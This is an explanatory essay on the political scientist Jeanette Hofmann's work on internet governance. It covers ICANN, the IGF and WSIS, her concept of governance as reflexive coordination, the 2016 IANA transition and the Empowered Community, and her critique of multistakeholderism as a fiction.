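# Jeanette Hofmann on internet governance and multistakeholder institutions

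## Which institutions does Hofmann study, and how did they arise?

Jeanette Hofmann is a German political scientist who studies internet governance, or how people make and contest the rules, norms and technical arrangements that shape the internet. Most of her work concerns a few unusual institutions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a US-based nonprofit, makes policy for the global directory of internet names. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual UN conference where participants discuss policy but make no binding decisions. No treaty places a single authority over these bodies, and Hofmann has spent about three decades asking how they came about and why anyone should accept them.

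She came to the subject in 1995, three years after a doctorate on German technology policy, by joining "Kulturraum Internet" (roughly, the internet as a cultural space), a project group at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. The critic Geert Lovink, who interviewed her for *Open Ends* in about 2004, says the group mapped the internet as a set of technical, cultural and political arrangements. Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann* lists her as director at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society since 2012, head of the WZB research group on the politics of digitalization since 2013, and professor of internet politics at the university since 2017. She also leads a group on technology, power and domination at the Weizenbaum Institute, another Berlin research centre.

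Hofmann has sat in many of the meetings she writes about. She was a civil society member of the German delegation to the UN World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) and served on ICANN's Nominating Committee. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann* records that she also took part in the IGF and co-chaired the executive committee of NETmundial+10, a conference on how internet governance processes should work. These roles gave her access that few academics have, but some of her judgements, particularly the more favourable ones about the IGF, rest partly on private conversations and personal experience that readers cannot check.

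### How a directory became political

Computers on the internet locate each other by numerical addresses, which are hard for people to remember. The domain name system (DNS) is the global directory that translates names such as example.org into those numbers. The root, a file at the top of the DNS hierarchy, lists every top-level domain (.com, .org, .de and so on), so whoever controls it decides which top-level domains exist. The operator of each top-level domain keeps the records for the names beneath it. No two parties can hold the same name or the same number, so somebody has to apply one set of allocation rules to the whole world.

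For some years this power attracted little notice. Hofmann explains why in a German essay on internet governance, published in Schünemann and Harnisch's *Wer regiert das Internet?* (2015). Engineers designed the DNS for a research network. They expected universities and laboratories to register their own names, foresaw no legal disputes and wrote no binding rules of use. When the World Wide Web arrived, search engines were still poor, so people relied on memorable names to find companies. Hofmann likens such a name to a good address in the city centre. By the mid-1990s litigants were asking courts whether trademark law applied to domain names, and whether a firm such as McDonald's had a right to the matching one. Courts could settle individual cases but could not set general rules for a worldwide directory, and no other body had a clear mandate to do so.

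### The regulatory void

In *Internet Governance* (2005), Hofmann described the field as a search process that aims to fill a regulatory void in legitimate and stable ways. The void arose because nobody had applied state sovereignty, the ordering principle of international telecommunications, to the internet.

In a 2015 essay, Hofmann compares the internet with older communication networks. States ran the post and the telephone as public monopolies at home and coordinated them abroad through treaties and specialised UN agencies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Public authorities decided what users could do with the network, and as late as the 1980s using a modem required the post office's approval. The internet developed in competition with multilateral efforts to build a common data network. Its engineers left control to the machines at the edges of the network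 and published open standards, so that no owner could veto a new service. When the network opened to private use in the early 1990s, governments had not defined what needed regulating or who was competent to regulate it.

In *Constellations of Trust and Distrust in Internet Governance* (2015), Hofmann argues that distrust can be a productive source of institutions. Her model is the modern constitution, which turns the fear of abused power into courts, elections and the division of powers, so that people can trust the system as a whole. The early internet community, then mostly North American, distrusted intergovernmental bodies and national authorities, so it built its own organisations. But these, she adds, had no division of power, independent courts or election procedure, the safeguards that make constitutional distrust work. The new organisations therefore soon attracted distrust themselves,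 both for their improvised character and for the US government's oversight of them.

The argument explains the engineers' preferences well but is weaker on why governments tolerated them, which had much to do with decisions by the United States government.

### Three periods, none of them final

Hofmann's 2005 history covers about fifteen years and picks out three periods in which the pace of change slackened for a while.

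She calls the first, which lasted until about the mid-1990s, the technical regime. Governance then meant little more than developing standards and administering identifiers, and engineers held authority. Their central forum was the IETF, which has no formal membership. Anyone may take part, and influence goes to those who contribute expertise and working time. Hofmann recalls in the 2015 essay that in the 1990s the IETF looked to her like a constitutional assembly for the internet, because its standards shape the conditions under which people communicate. Jon Postel, the main developer of the DNS, allocated addresses and top-level domains under the title of Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. At first this authority consisted only of Postel, whom nobody had elected or nominated.

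This worked while the people who ran the network and the people who used it were largely the same. It broke down over trademarks and who could create new top-level domains. Engineers could show that a directory would work with a thousand more entries, but their expertise couldn't settle who deserved them. Even on technical matters, they could only make recommendations. IETF standards succeed if the market adopts them, and Hofmann cites the botched move to a new addressing system with a larger pool of addresses as an example of the problems this can cause.

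The second period followed the privatisation of the network's infrastructure. In 1998 the US government initiated ICANN and asked it to resolve the conflicts over the DNS from the bottom up, with all affected groups taking part. ICANN's authority rested on contracts with the companies that run generic top-level domains and those that sell domain names to the public. The US government had made itself the supervisor of this arrangement, a role it presented as lasting only a few years. Hofmann (2007), in *Wandel von Staatlichkeit*, called the arrangement self-regulation in the shadow of state oversight.

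Hofmann argues that ICANN did not settle the matter because the stakeholders could not agree on policy, and many of them were unwilling to delegate authority to ICANN at all. One example is its "At Large" membership, the body of individual internet users. Five directors represented these users on the board, and ICANN held elections for At Large seats in 2000. Critics inside the organisation attacked the elections as unrepresentative, and a reform in 2002 reduced the users' presence on the board to one non-voting liaison. Hofmann told Lovink that the charge was true but beside the point. She said that global elections cannot be representative, and that the governments and companies in ICANN were not representative either, yet only the users lost their seats for it. Hofmann was involved in these fights, but one can recognise this unequal treatment without taking her side.

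ICANN also disappointed those who had expected a private body to be quicker than a public one. It took nearly fifteen years to set up a procedure for adding top-level domains, and Hofmann concluded in 2015 that it made policy as slowly as any other organisation.

The third period began when the argument moved to the UN. WSIS met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, with preparatory conferences from 2002. It was originally about the digital divide, the gap in access between rich and poor countries, but the preparations turned into a dispute over who should run the internet. Many developing countries wanted to place the internet under a UN organisation. In her interview with Lovink, Hofmann gives their reasons as she heard them at the time: the internet affected national sovereignty, internet telephony threatened the revenues of state telephone monopolies, and spam and viruses seemed to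 call for action between governments. ICANN's committee of governments had mostly reflected the outlook of wealthy countries. The United States and some others defended the private regime.

Hofmann's own position was between the camps. She thought unilateral US control of the root was unacceptable in principle but "to a large extent a theoretical concern" in practice, because the US government would never dare to delete a domain such as .fr with so many critics watching.

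At WSIS authority was the very thing in dispute, and the summit did not assign it to anyone. The 2005 article appeared some months before the Tunis meeting and so could not record the outcome. Hofmann wrote then that a stable regime still seemed a long way off. She did think the summit had redirected the search: state intervention had lost its bad name, and interest was growing in a multistakeholder approach, in which governments, companies and civil society take part in policymaking as recognised groups. (A decade later she would call this approach a fiction that people try to put into practice, in *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance* (2016).)

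US supervision continued for about ten years after the summit. It came under pressure in 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by US intelligence. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, herself a target, condemned the surveillance before the UN General Assembly, and several organisations that operate the internet's infrastructure distanced themselves from the US government. In March 2014 the US government announced that it intended to give up its oversight under certain conditions, and in 2016 it did. Hofmann read the episode as a new round of the same search, because somebody now had to work out who a private body like ICANN would answer to.

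### A definition by compromise

Between the Geneva and Tunis summits, a UN Working Group on Internet Governance tried to establish what the dispute was about. Its members came from governments, business, civil society and the technical community. In 2005 they defined internet governance as the "development and application" of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes" that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. Under this definition, governments, the private sector and civil society do this work "in their respective roles".

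Hofmann later criticised this wording, above all the last phrase, as a political compromise. Judging by the positions at the summit, the phrase probably worked as a compromise because it does not define anyone's role. A government that wanted a UN agency in charge could take it to mean that public policy belongs to states, while a defender of ICANN could take it to mean that technical management belongs to private bodies, so both could sign. But a political scientist wants to find out who decides, and the definition leaves that open. Hofmann's own later definition, governance as reflexive coordination, starts from moments when such roles are open to renegotiation.

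The group's members view the definition more favourably than Hofmann does. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025) reports that, at a reunion in June 2025, they agreed it had held up well. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a civil society member of the group, thought it general enough to cover the governance of artificial intelligence too. They were judging their own work, but they are right that the definition has lasted. That does not answer Hofmann's complaint, because later events are unlikely to contradict a definition that leaves the roles open.

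In December 2025, at WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the summit, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirmed the definition, including the phrase "respective roles". A later paragraph calls for internet governance to remain global and multistakeholder. It adds international organisations and the technical and academic communities to the list of participants, who are again to act according to "their respective roles and responsibilities".

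### The forum that became permanent

After three years of talks, the governments at Tunis had no agreement in sight, so their closing document, the Tunis Agenda, provided for a new forum where the discussion could continue. This Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first met in Athens in 2006 with a few hundred participants, and by 2014 it drew 2,400. It cannot make decisions, and in Hofmann's account its only formal output was a chair's report that summarised the discussions as neutrally as possible. Many participants found that too little, but Hofmann saw an advantage in it because delegates at intergovernmental conferences tend to spend their energy on the wording of texts. She credited the forum with creating a global public for a few weeks each year and, over time, a shared language for the problems.

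She also wrote that the IGF was supposed to resolve the conflict over who manages names and numbers, but that by 2015 this purpose had more or less disappeared among many other topics. If the participants had any common goal left, she wrote, it was to keep the forum alive, because its mandate ran for only five years at a time. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, the UN renewed that mandate in 2010 and 2015.

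The General Assembly ended the cycle with the WSIS+20 resolution, adopted without a vote on 17 December 2025. Under the resolution, the IGF "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations", with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. According to the resolution, more than 170 national, regional and youth forums have grown up around the annual meeting. The Assembly also asked the IGF to set up a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part, a modest concession to states that wanted a more intergovernmental process, but gave the forum no power to make decisions.

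The Assembly left the question of money for later, inviting the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund the forum sustainably. In a 2026 statement to the IGF, the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the open internet, said that securing adequate resources was still to be done. The society's foundation had given more than $520,000 in 2025 to the IGF's trust fund, 37 of the national and regional forums, and 25 schools of internet governance.

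## What does she mean by governance, and how does it differ from regulation?

The 2005 working group's definition gives researchers little idea of what to look for. Hofmann took up this problem with Christian Katzenbach and Kirsten Gollatz, two colleagues at the Humboldt Institute. Their working paper *Between Coordination and Regulation* (August 2014) reviewed the literature and concluded that scholars of internet governance were relying on partly contradictory notions of governance. A revised article, *Between coordination and regulation*, went online in 2016 and appeared in print in 2017.

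Some scholars take governance to mean deliberate steering, or trying to change how others behave, such as through a trademark law or ICANN's contract with a company that sells domain names. This definition leaves out most of what orders the internet from day to day, such as engineers' habits and informal understandings between network operators. Other scholars define governance broadly enough to include these. But two people who expect each other to answer emails within a day also create some order online, and if that counts as governance, the word no longer distinguishes governance from any other kind of order.

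### Coordination, governance, regulation

Hofmann and her co-authors start from coordination, the mutual adjustment by which people get things done together. Most of it is routine. People follow expectations that they rarely put into words and have no reason to think about while things go well.

Hofmann and colleagues define governance as "reflexive coordination". It begins at a "critical moment", when a routine becomes problematic and the people involved have to revise it. They then have to negotiate how to coordinate, as well as coordinating.

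Regulation is a targeted intervention, public or private, meant to influence the behaviour of others. A company regulates when it rewrites its terms of service, and a parliament regulates when it passes a law. People may turn to regulation at a critical moment, but they may also settle the matter without it. Much regulation also happens when nobody is questioning the rules.

The scheme combines existing ideas. The French economics of conventions treats coordination as something people have to achieve, usually by relying on shared conventions that they notice only when in doubt. The idea of the critical moment comes from the same circle, particularly the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who studied how people in a dispute stop what they are doing and demand reasons from each other. Actor-network theorists such as Bruno Latour count technical objects among the things that hold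 a social order together. This is useful for studying the internet, where a default setting or a piece of routing equipment can stabilise a routine as firmly as a written rule. The term "reflexive coordination" goes back to the German political scientist Holger Straßheim.

The exchange of traffic between networks, one of the paper's examples, shows how each term applies to a different part of a case. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and a customer of one can reach a customer of another only if the two exchange traffic, directly or through others. Suppose that two operators carry each other's traffic free of charge because the volumes in both directions are about equal. Their engineers watch the link and add capacity when it fills up. Calling this coordination draws attention to working habits and equipment that one would not find by reading statutes.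 It does not bring out any conflict of interest, since the operators need not justify equal volumes as the measure of fairness as long as nobody asks.

Now one operator wins a large video service as a customer and sends five times as much traffic as it receives. The other refuses to expand the link without payment, and films begin to stutter. Should the sender pay for the load, or should the receiving network, whose own customers asked for the films? Once the operators argue about which rule should apply, and perhaps draw in the video service and consumer groups, they are engaged in governance. The term helps identify the argument and the people who manage to join it, but it is less useful for predicting who will win. The outcome may depend on the fact that one operator controls the only route to several million households and is able to wait.

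Regulation begins if a public authority forbids the charge, or if the receiving operator announces that any network sending more than twice as much traffic as it receives must pay. In both cases, an identifiable party makes a rule with an identifiable aim. But a researcher who looked only for regulation would find none in the years of free exchange, and would probably begin the history with the authority's order.

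### How ICANN lost its supervisor

Hofmann and her co-authors call the end of US oversight of ICANN a governance situation "par excellence". They wrote during the negotiations, so they could point to the critical moment but not yet assess the result.

The routine in this case was a contract under which ICANN coordinated the internet's unique names and numbers for an agency in the US Department of Commerce. The agency periodically decided whether to renew it. Many governments resented this, but everybody knew who could call ICANN to account. In March 2014, after the Snowden disclosures, the agency announced that it would pass its role to a global multistakeholder community if the community produced a proposal that met the agency's criteria. It ruled out any solution led by governments. The contract expired on 30 September 2016, and the next day ICANN (2016) declared that the transition, which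 it traced back to 1998, was complete.

In between, the participants had to work out who or what would replace the US government. The technical work went to a new ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, as Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016) records. Much of the negotiation, though, concerned ICANN's own constitution. According to ICANN's summary of the changes, the new bylaws revised how the board must treat advice from governments and how people can contest its decisions. They also incorporated the periodic reviews that ICANN had agreed to in an earlier document with the Department of Commerce.

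The main invention was the Empowered Community. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* define it as a nonprofit association under Californian law, made up of five existing ICANN bodies representing the regional address registries, the managers of country-code domains, the groups concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments. The association has no property or staff. Since 1 October 2016 it has formally appointed fifteen of ICANN's sixteen voting directors, although it must accept whoever the nominating bodies put forward. Individual users, whose representation on the board was reduced to a non-voting liaison in 2002, nominate one of the fifteen.

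The Empowered Community matters mainly because it can undo decisions. Every director it appoints must first sign a letter accepting that the community may remove them at any time and for any reason. ICANN's *Empowered Community* lists nine powers. The community's five bodies can recall the board, reject budgets and strategic plans, and block ordinary changes to the bylaws. Fundamental bylaws cannot change without their approval. They can also take a dispute to independent review, and if they win, the board has 30 days to comply. As a last resort, they can sue.

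According to *The empowered community that is not a member*, a trade-press analysis from BTW Media, the community cannot make policy for domain names or propose a bylaw of its own. Most of its powers require several of the five bodies to agree. Recalling the board requires support from four of them, with no more than one opposed.

All three of the paper's terms apply here, so the case is less pure than "par excellence" suggests. The US government's conditions for its departure were regulation, because they were meant to influence what others would propose. The negotiation that followed was governance. It produced mostly new instruments for regulation, since a community that can dismiss directors can intervene against a board whose conduct it dislikes.

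### Does a forum without decisions govern anything?

The subtitle of the 2017 article, "Finding the governance in Internet governance", is apparently a reply to Michel van Eeten and Milton Mueller's *Where is the governance in internet governance?* (2013). Van Eeten and Mueller had complained that scholars applied the label to a handful of global institutions, chiefly ICANN, WSIS and the IGF, and neglected the less formal settings in which network operators and others produce much of the internet's actual order. The IGF was an awkward case for them because governments had created it without the power to decide anything, which made it unclear why a student of governance should look there.

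Hofmann and her co-authors accept half of this, since they too want the field to include the dealings between network operators. But in their working paper they also count "discursive arenas like the IGF" among the things that have an ordering effect. By their definition, people who meet to question how the internet's rules come about may be taking part in governance even if no vote follows.

Van Eeten and Mueller can't base their objection only on the lack of formal outcomes, because the informal arrangements they want scholars to study often lack them too. Their better argument is about effects. The outcome of a dispute between two operators over a link affects whether traffic flows, whereas a panel discussion may leave every rule and routine unchanged. The definition of reflexive coordination makes the IGF a candidate for governance, but to answer this argument, somebody would still have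 to find a routine that participants revised because of what they discussed there.

*In search of internet governance* (Ziewitz and Pentzold, 2013) argues that scholarly accounts of governance help to "perform", or bring about, the worlds they describe. Its example is the "Twitter Joke Trial", in which an English court convicted a man who had joked in a tweet about blowing up an airport, a verdict that a higher court later overturned. People and technologies take on different and sometimes conflicting roles depending on how one tells the story. If that is right, any definition of governance, including Hofmann's, helps to bring about what it describes.

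Other researchers have mostly used the article as a starting point. The 2016 study *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites* builds on it to examine how participants compete to get their ideas written into policy. Later works that cite it cover subjects as varied as data ethics, digital sovereignty and why policymakers do nothing. Direct criticism of the definition is harder to find, so the objections below are inferences from the cases.

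### Who decides that a moment is critical?

If governance starts when a routine becomes problematic, it matters who gets to call it problematic. Many developing countries objected to US control of the domain name system at WSIS, but the US government's contract continued for another decade. The renegotiation began when the US government announced that it was ready to give up its role. Both episodes fit the definition because people questioned an established arrangement, but only the party that held the contract could turn the question into a change of rules. Boltanski and Thévenot describe disputes in which people interrupt each other and ask for justification. Their account suits two network operators of similar size better than this case.

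A smaller dispute inside ICANN raises the same difficulty. The bylaws require a review of ICANN's accountability and transparency at least every five years, but the board kept putting off the fourth review. NRO's *Community Reconsideration Petition from ALAC to the Empowered Community Administration* (2025) records that At-Large, the committee for individual users, petitioned for reconsideration in June 2025. The petition needed the support of one more of the five bodies. According to BTW Media, the managers of country-code domains shared the concern about delays but thought the review system needed a pause and a rethink first. No other body joined, and the petition lapsed.

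A year later At-Large tried to block a bylaw change on the timing of such reviews. Its representative, Zuck (2026), wrote to the other bodies in *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* that it might be better for ICANN to stay in breach of its own rules than to get round them like this. The ASO (2026), which represents the address registries, asked its regional communities and received no input in favour. On 9 June 2026 the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) certified that no other body had offered support in time.

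In At-Large's view, a routine had clearly failed. The others either disagreed or did not want this remedy. Under ICANN's bylaws, one body can raise a concern, but a second has to support it before the five hold a joint discussion. The definition has no such rule, which is defensible in a framework intended for empirical research, but a researcher who uses it has to report whose concerns counted and whose didn't.

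The definition also has trouble with power that nobody challenges. For long stretches between 1998 and 2014 the US government's authority over ICANN was secure, and on this definition those were the periods with the least governance. Hofmann and her co-authors can partly answer this by describing the contract and its renewals as regulation, but that doesn't account for power that requires no intervention. An operator with the only route to several million households may get good terms without demanding them, because smaller networks anticipate what it would do. Under the three terms this counts only as coordination, which doesn't capture how much more one side adjusts than the other.

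It is also hard to say when governance in this sense has failed. Regulation fails if people do not change their behaviour as intended, and coordination fails when people can no longer adjust to each other. Governance begins when coordination fails, but the definition does not specify what result it should reach. One possible test is whether the renegotiation produces a routine that participants can rely on again.

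By that test the ICANN handover did fairly well. The new procedure for changing fundamental bylaws works, at least when the parties broadly agree. In July 2026 the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified changes to the rules for overseeing the technical functions. BTW Media reports that four bodies supported the changes and the governments abstained. The record on accountability reviews is worse, since the five-year cycle broke down and both attempts to contest the delay failed at the first stage. BTW Media concludes that the community's powers are better suited to stopping an extreme departure by the board than to dealing with ordinary grievances. A review cycle that ran on time would pass the test but might still be unfair, because people can come to rely on a bad rule too.

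## Why does she call multistakeholder governance a fiction?

ICANN and the IGF both justify themselves by the multistakeholder approach. Since the 1990s it has also spread to forestry, dam building, consumer goods and development aid, although most case studies report disappointing results. Many researchers look for the causes of failure and ways to remove them. Hofmann wanted to know why the approach keeps gaining support despite these results. She gave her answer in the 2016 article and updated it in a shorter version, *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (2020).

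### What the word means

Hofmann uses "fiction" to mean an account that gives coherence to a messy reality and guides what people do about it, rather than in its everyday sense of something untrue. She takes the idea from the political theorist Yaron Ezrahi, who held that politics cannot do without fictions. People treat notions such as "civil society" or "the public sphere" as facts and act accordingly. The will of the people is another example, though not one of hers. Millions of voters don't share a single will, but governments leave office when an election is taken to express one.

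Hofmann takes the idea of narrative from the historian Hayden White. He argued that anyone who turns scattered facts into an account has to select and order them in a way that suggests a lesson, and that academics use the same plots as novelists: satire, tragedy, comedy and romance. Hofmann classes the multistakeholder story as a romance, in which globalisation has moved decisions out of citizens' reach, governments can't cope alone, and new partnerships put things right. The plot is based on what Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls an imaginary, a shared belief about how society works and ought to work that has become part of its institutions. Here the belief is that democracy can be extended beyond national borders.

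Hofmann also calls the story performative, because people who believe in it change the world to fit it. They set up stakeholder groups, reserve seats for them, and criticise each other for leaving somebody out. They even work towards some goals that Ezrahi would call a publicly "believable impossibility".

The history of the word gives her some support. According to the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), nobody said "multistakeholder" when ICANN was founded. People often said "privatization", and the Clinton administration planned for a global internet community to govern itself through private contracts. Hofmann dates the word's arrival in internet governance to 2005, when it offered WSIS a middle way between private and public regulation. By 2013, an ICANN guide for beginners described a "multistakeholder model" that puts individuals, industry, non-commercial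 interests and governments on an equal level, which gave others a standard by which to judge ICANN.

But people demanded inclusion in internet governance before it was called "multistakeholder". ICANN's original bylaws reserved nine of the nineteen board seats for directors chosen by internet users. The multistakeholder story gave these existing expectations a name and a plot, and probably made them harder to reject.

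Hofmann finds three promises in the story: that multistakeholder bodies will represent everyone affected, make global policy more democratic, and produce better results than governments do alone.

### Who counts as a stakeholder?

The IGF was the first internet governance body built explicitly on the multistakeholder principle. Its founding document lists four categories of participant: governments, business, civil society and intergovernmental organisations. Participants disliked these categories from the start. Civil society and the technical community both felt misrepresented and asked for categories of their own. The categories matter in practice because they determine how many seats each group gets on committees and workshop panels.

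A harder problem is that people in the same category often disagree. Suppose a free speech group and a child protection group both attend a discussion of encrypted messaging as civil society. The free speech group may find its closest allies among technology companies and the child protection group among police ministries, but the two have to share a seat. Hofmann finds it ironic that civil society, the keenest supporter of multistakeholder representation, has the most trouble fitting its members into it. Governments have similar difficulties.

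She draws here on Milton Mueller, who wrote in 2010 that participants spent "countless hours" holding the stakeholder groups together and negotiating the boundaries between them, and on Dmitry Epstein, who wrote that people have to "enact" the stakeholder model continually. In Hofmann's view, a significant part of the collaboration at the IGF goes into this work, since the groups do not exist independently of it.

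### The election of 2000

ICANN had tried to represent people more directly in October 2000, when it let internet users elect directors. Each of five world regions chose one director in an online vote open to anyone with an email address and a postal address. The Carter Center monitored the election, and its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* records that about 158,000 people registered. Some 76,000 completed a second step, which required a code sent by post, and 34,035 voted. Because every region elected one director, the 130 voters in Africa had as much representation as the 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific.

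Hofmann was a candidate. A nominating committee filled five of the seven places on the European ballot, leaving two for the candidates with the most endorsements from members. A tally by Bertola (2000), a fellow candidate, shows that 72 people competed for those two places. Hofmann came second with 1,270 endorsements, behind Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, who had 2,886. Müller-Maguhn then won the seat with almost 6,000 of the 11,309 European votes. Lovink is mistaken in introducing Hofmann as having been elected, as ICANN's *Andy Mueller-Maguhn* confirms.

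The election's registration servers could not handle the demand, and for half of the first day people had trouble voting. The Carter Center considered the election largely open, competitive and transparent, but found it virtually impossible to assess the integrity of the voters' list. *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), which Hofmann co-wrote for the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, was more favourable. It reported that participants widely saw the election as legitimate, and recommended that users elect at least as many directors as ICANN's three supporting organisations combined. ICANN's 2002 reform instead ended the election of directors by users.

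In *European Region Nominee*, her statement as a candidate, Hofmann tied ICANN's legitimacy to its becoming "a democratic body that represents all users" affected by its decisions. That is close to the promise of global representation she would later analyse as a fiction. Yet in 2004 she told Lovink that, as far as she remembered, nobody had ever expected the elections to be globally representative. The two statements are compatible if representing users means giving them a voice, and being representative means mirroring the world's population. Critics inside ICANN demanded that the elections mirror the world's population, and used their failure to do so to abolish the voice they gave users. The episode suggests that an impossible ideal can also be useful to people who want to exclude somebody, because they can choose whom to hold to it. Hofmann's later account leaves this use of the ideal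 rather in the background.

Hofmann had already said in the interview that international organisations gain a reputation for openness by admitting civil society groups, while the groups get little influence over policy and have to defend their own legitimacy. The five user directors had hardly any effect on ICANN's policies for the domain name system.

### Fifteen steps and a board

Hofmann concedes that the ICANN community never uses the word "democracy" about itself. She applies it anyway, because the US government's 1998 plan for ICANN demanded representation, openness and transparency. She also cites the political theorist Robert Dahl, whose standards of democracy include an equal vote and control of the agenda. She thinks these standards apply to ICANN because Dahl meant them for associations and not for territorial states.

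Hofmann counts at least fifteen steps in ICANN's most formal procedure for making policy. It begins when somebody identifies an issue, continues through rounds of reports and public comment, and ends with a recommendation to the board. Anyone can follow and contribute to the process, which has become more open over the years. But the board makes the final decision, advised by ICANN's staff, whom Hofmann calls a very influential but informal filter between the community and the board.

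Many democratic procedures are long and end with a vote by a small body, so the number of steps proves little. The frequency with which the board departs from what the process recommends would be better evidence, but her chapter has no figures on this. She also cites no source for the influence of the staff. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study reported in 2001 that many people thought the board and staff made decisions from the top down, but this is only partly independent support because she belonged to the group.

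Hofmann observes that participants complain about ICANN's democratic failings, sometimes bitterly, but do not conclude that the multistakeholder approach is wrong. Instead, they demand more multistakeholder governance, as they did in the negotiations that led to the Empowered Community. The approach was supposed to solve the problems of global regulation, but she writes that at ICANN it has become a long-term agenda in itself.

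### What would count as a result?

The third promise is hard to assess at the IGF because participants don't agree on what it should produce. In 2012 a UN working group sided with those who wanted more tangible results than dialogue, and proposed that the IGF take up specific policy questions and document the range of opinion on each. Some participants still thought the dialogue a waste of time, while others believed it brought expertise and values closer together. Epstein suggested that the forum had made it normal to include non-state actors in processes between governments. Hofmann observes that people mostly judge the IGF by how it conducts its discussions and seldom by their results.

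In 2020 she wrote that nobody had carried out an empirical study of the IGF's impact and quality. Related research had addressed other questions. *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites*, for instance, examines the ideas that emerged from a UN working group on enhanced cooperation, which is a different body. The lack of an impact study weakens the case of the IGF's defenders, but it also means Hofmann can say only that they have not shown better outcomes, not that there are none.

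She therefore has to look elsewhere for evidence that multistakeholder arrangements perform poorly, mainly to environmental policy. Her chief example is a review by Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*. It draws on an analysis of 340 partnerships registered with the UN in connection with the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development. The analysis was done more than five years after the partnerships began. About 38 percent had little or no measurable output. Of those that did produce something, roughly 42 percent did work not directly related to their stated goals. Altogether, 211 of the 340 were inactive, had no output or were doing something other than what they had announced.

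Many of these partnerships barely existed as organisations. Only 30 percent seemed to have staff, 23 percent had office space and 15 percent indicated a budget plan. Pattberg and Widerberg also found that partnerships had not created new norms where governments had left gaps, or brought previously marginalised groups into global policymaking. They name some successes, including the vaccine alliance GAVI and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable logging. Still, *Make it or break it*, a more recent article on barriers to such partnerships, lists a series of studies up to 2024 that criticise their limited effects.

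The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism* (2019) makes a distinction that affects how much of this applies to the internet. The World Health Organization works with companies and the World Bank subcontracts to charities, but states remain in charge of both. In an "executive" multistakeholder body, the participants make the decisions themselves and do not answer to an intergovernmental organisation. The foundation's examples are the Forest Stewardship Council and ICANN.

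International organisations and state agencies led most of the Johannesburg partnerships, so many of them probably belong with the first kind. ICANN has staff, an income and contracts that bind the companies it regulates, so it has more in common with the Forest Stewardship Council, one of the successes, than with a partnership that has no office. The 211 failures are therefore weak evidence about whether ICANN is effective. They are somewhat more relevant to the IGF, which has often been short of money, but the measure suits it badly because a forum that exists to hold discussions matches its activities to its goals simply by meeting.

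The finding about marginalised groups probably transfers best. Following a fifteen-step process for years takes time, money and usually good English, and people who lack these in environmental policy are likely to lack them in internet policy too.

### Could anything prove her wrong?

Hofmann writes that the idea of democratising global regulation "seems to withstand all evidence to the contrary." A critic could object that her own theory is also hard to disprove, because the fiction can explain both how people reach a good result when a multistakeholder body does well and why they carry on when it does badly.

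The theory makes a testable claim, that people act differently because of the story. Testing it would require comparing organizations that promote the story with ones that don't. Hofmann has no such comparison, because she chose ICANN and the IGF to illustrate her argument and both strongly promote the multistakeholder approach. Diplomats at purely intergovernmental conferences also argue about seats and titles. At the IGF, the stakeholder categories determine who sits on committees, so people have reason to fight over them even if they don't believe in global representation.

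ICANN's 2002 reform fits her account poorly, because a widely shared ideal of inclusion did not stop the other groups from removing the weakest one. The aftermath fits better. Users' representatives kept pressing for a larger role under the same ideal, and they now nominate one voting director. This is weaker evidence than a comparison would provide, but it has some value because events could have turned out differently.

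*The Myth of Multistakeholder Governance* offers a rival explanation for why the story lasts. It argues that established powers, above all the United States and its technology industry, use the language of participation to legitimise arrangements that benefit them. Hofmann accepts that power over public debate is very unequal, but maintains that no single actor can shape it. The rival account explains well why the US government preferred ICANN to a UN agency, but explains less well why civil society groups, who have gained least from the approach, defend it most. Hofmann can explain their loyalty, because the story offers them an identity, a chance to participate and a cause. Both explanations can be true, each of different participants.

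A second objection is that Hofmann is too close to her subject. She states that the chapter combines a review of the literature with her long experience as a participant. For the 2001 study, she co-wrote the section on Europe, which lists the contributors' personal experience among its sources, and she had been on the European ballot. *Verfahren der Willensbildung und Selbstverwaltung im Internet* (2002), by Hofmann and Schattschneider, examines ICANN's bylaws and the same election.

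Her account of the IGF's stakeholder groups has support from Mueller and Epstein, but her remark about the influence of ICANN's staff depends much more on trust in her judgement. Her involvement doesn't seem to have made her lenient, since in 2020 she criticises an ideal she campaigned for in 2000.

### Sorting and grading

Other scholars have treated the gap between the term and the practice as a problem of classification. In *Multistakeholderism*, Raymond and DeNardis (2015) count governance as multistakeholder only if it involves at least two classes of actors, a shared public issue, and procedural rules that spread authority among the participants. They then sort cases by which kinds of actors take part and what authority these actors have over each other. This makes it easier to see that ICANN makes binding policy and the IGF cannot, a difference that matters because Hofmann discusses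 both under one narrative.

Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, prefers to grade multistakeholder processes. He thinks judging them as simply multistakeholder or not is too crude, and has let organisers claim the label for processes that are not particularly open. He proposes four largely independent criteria, so a process can do well on one and badly on another.

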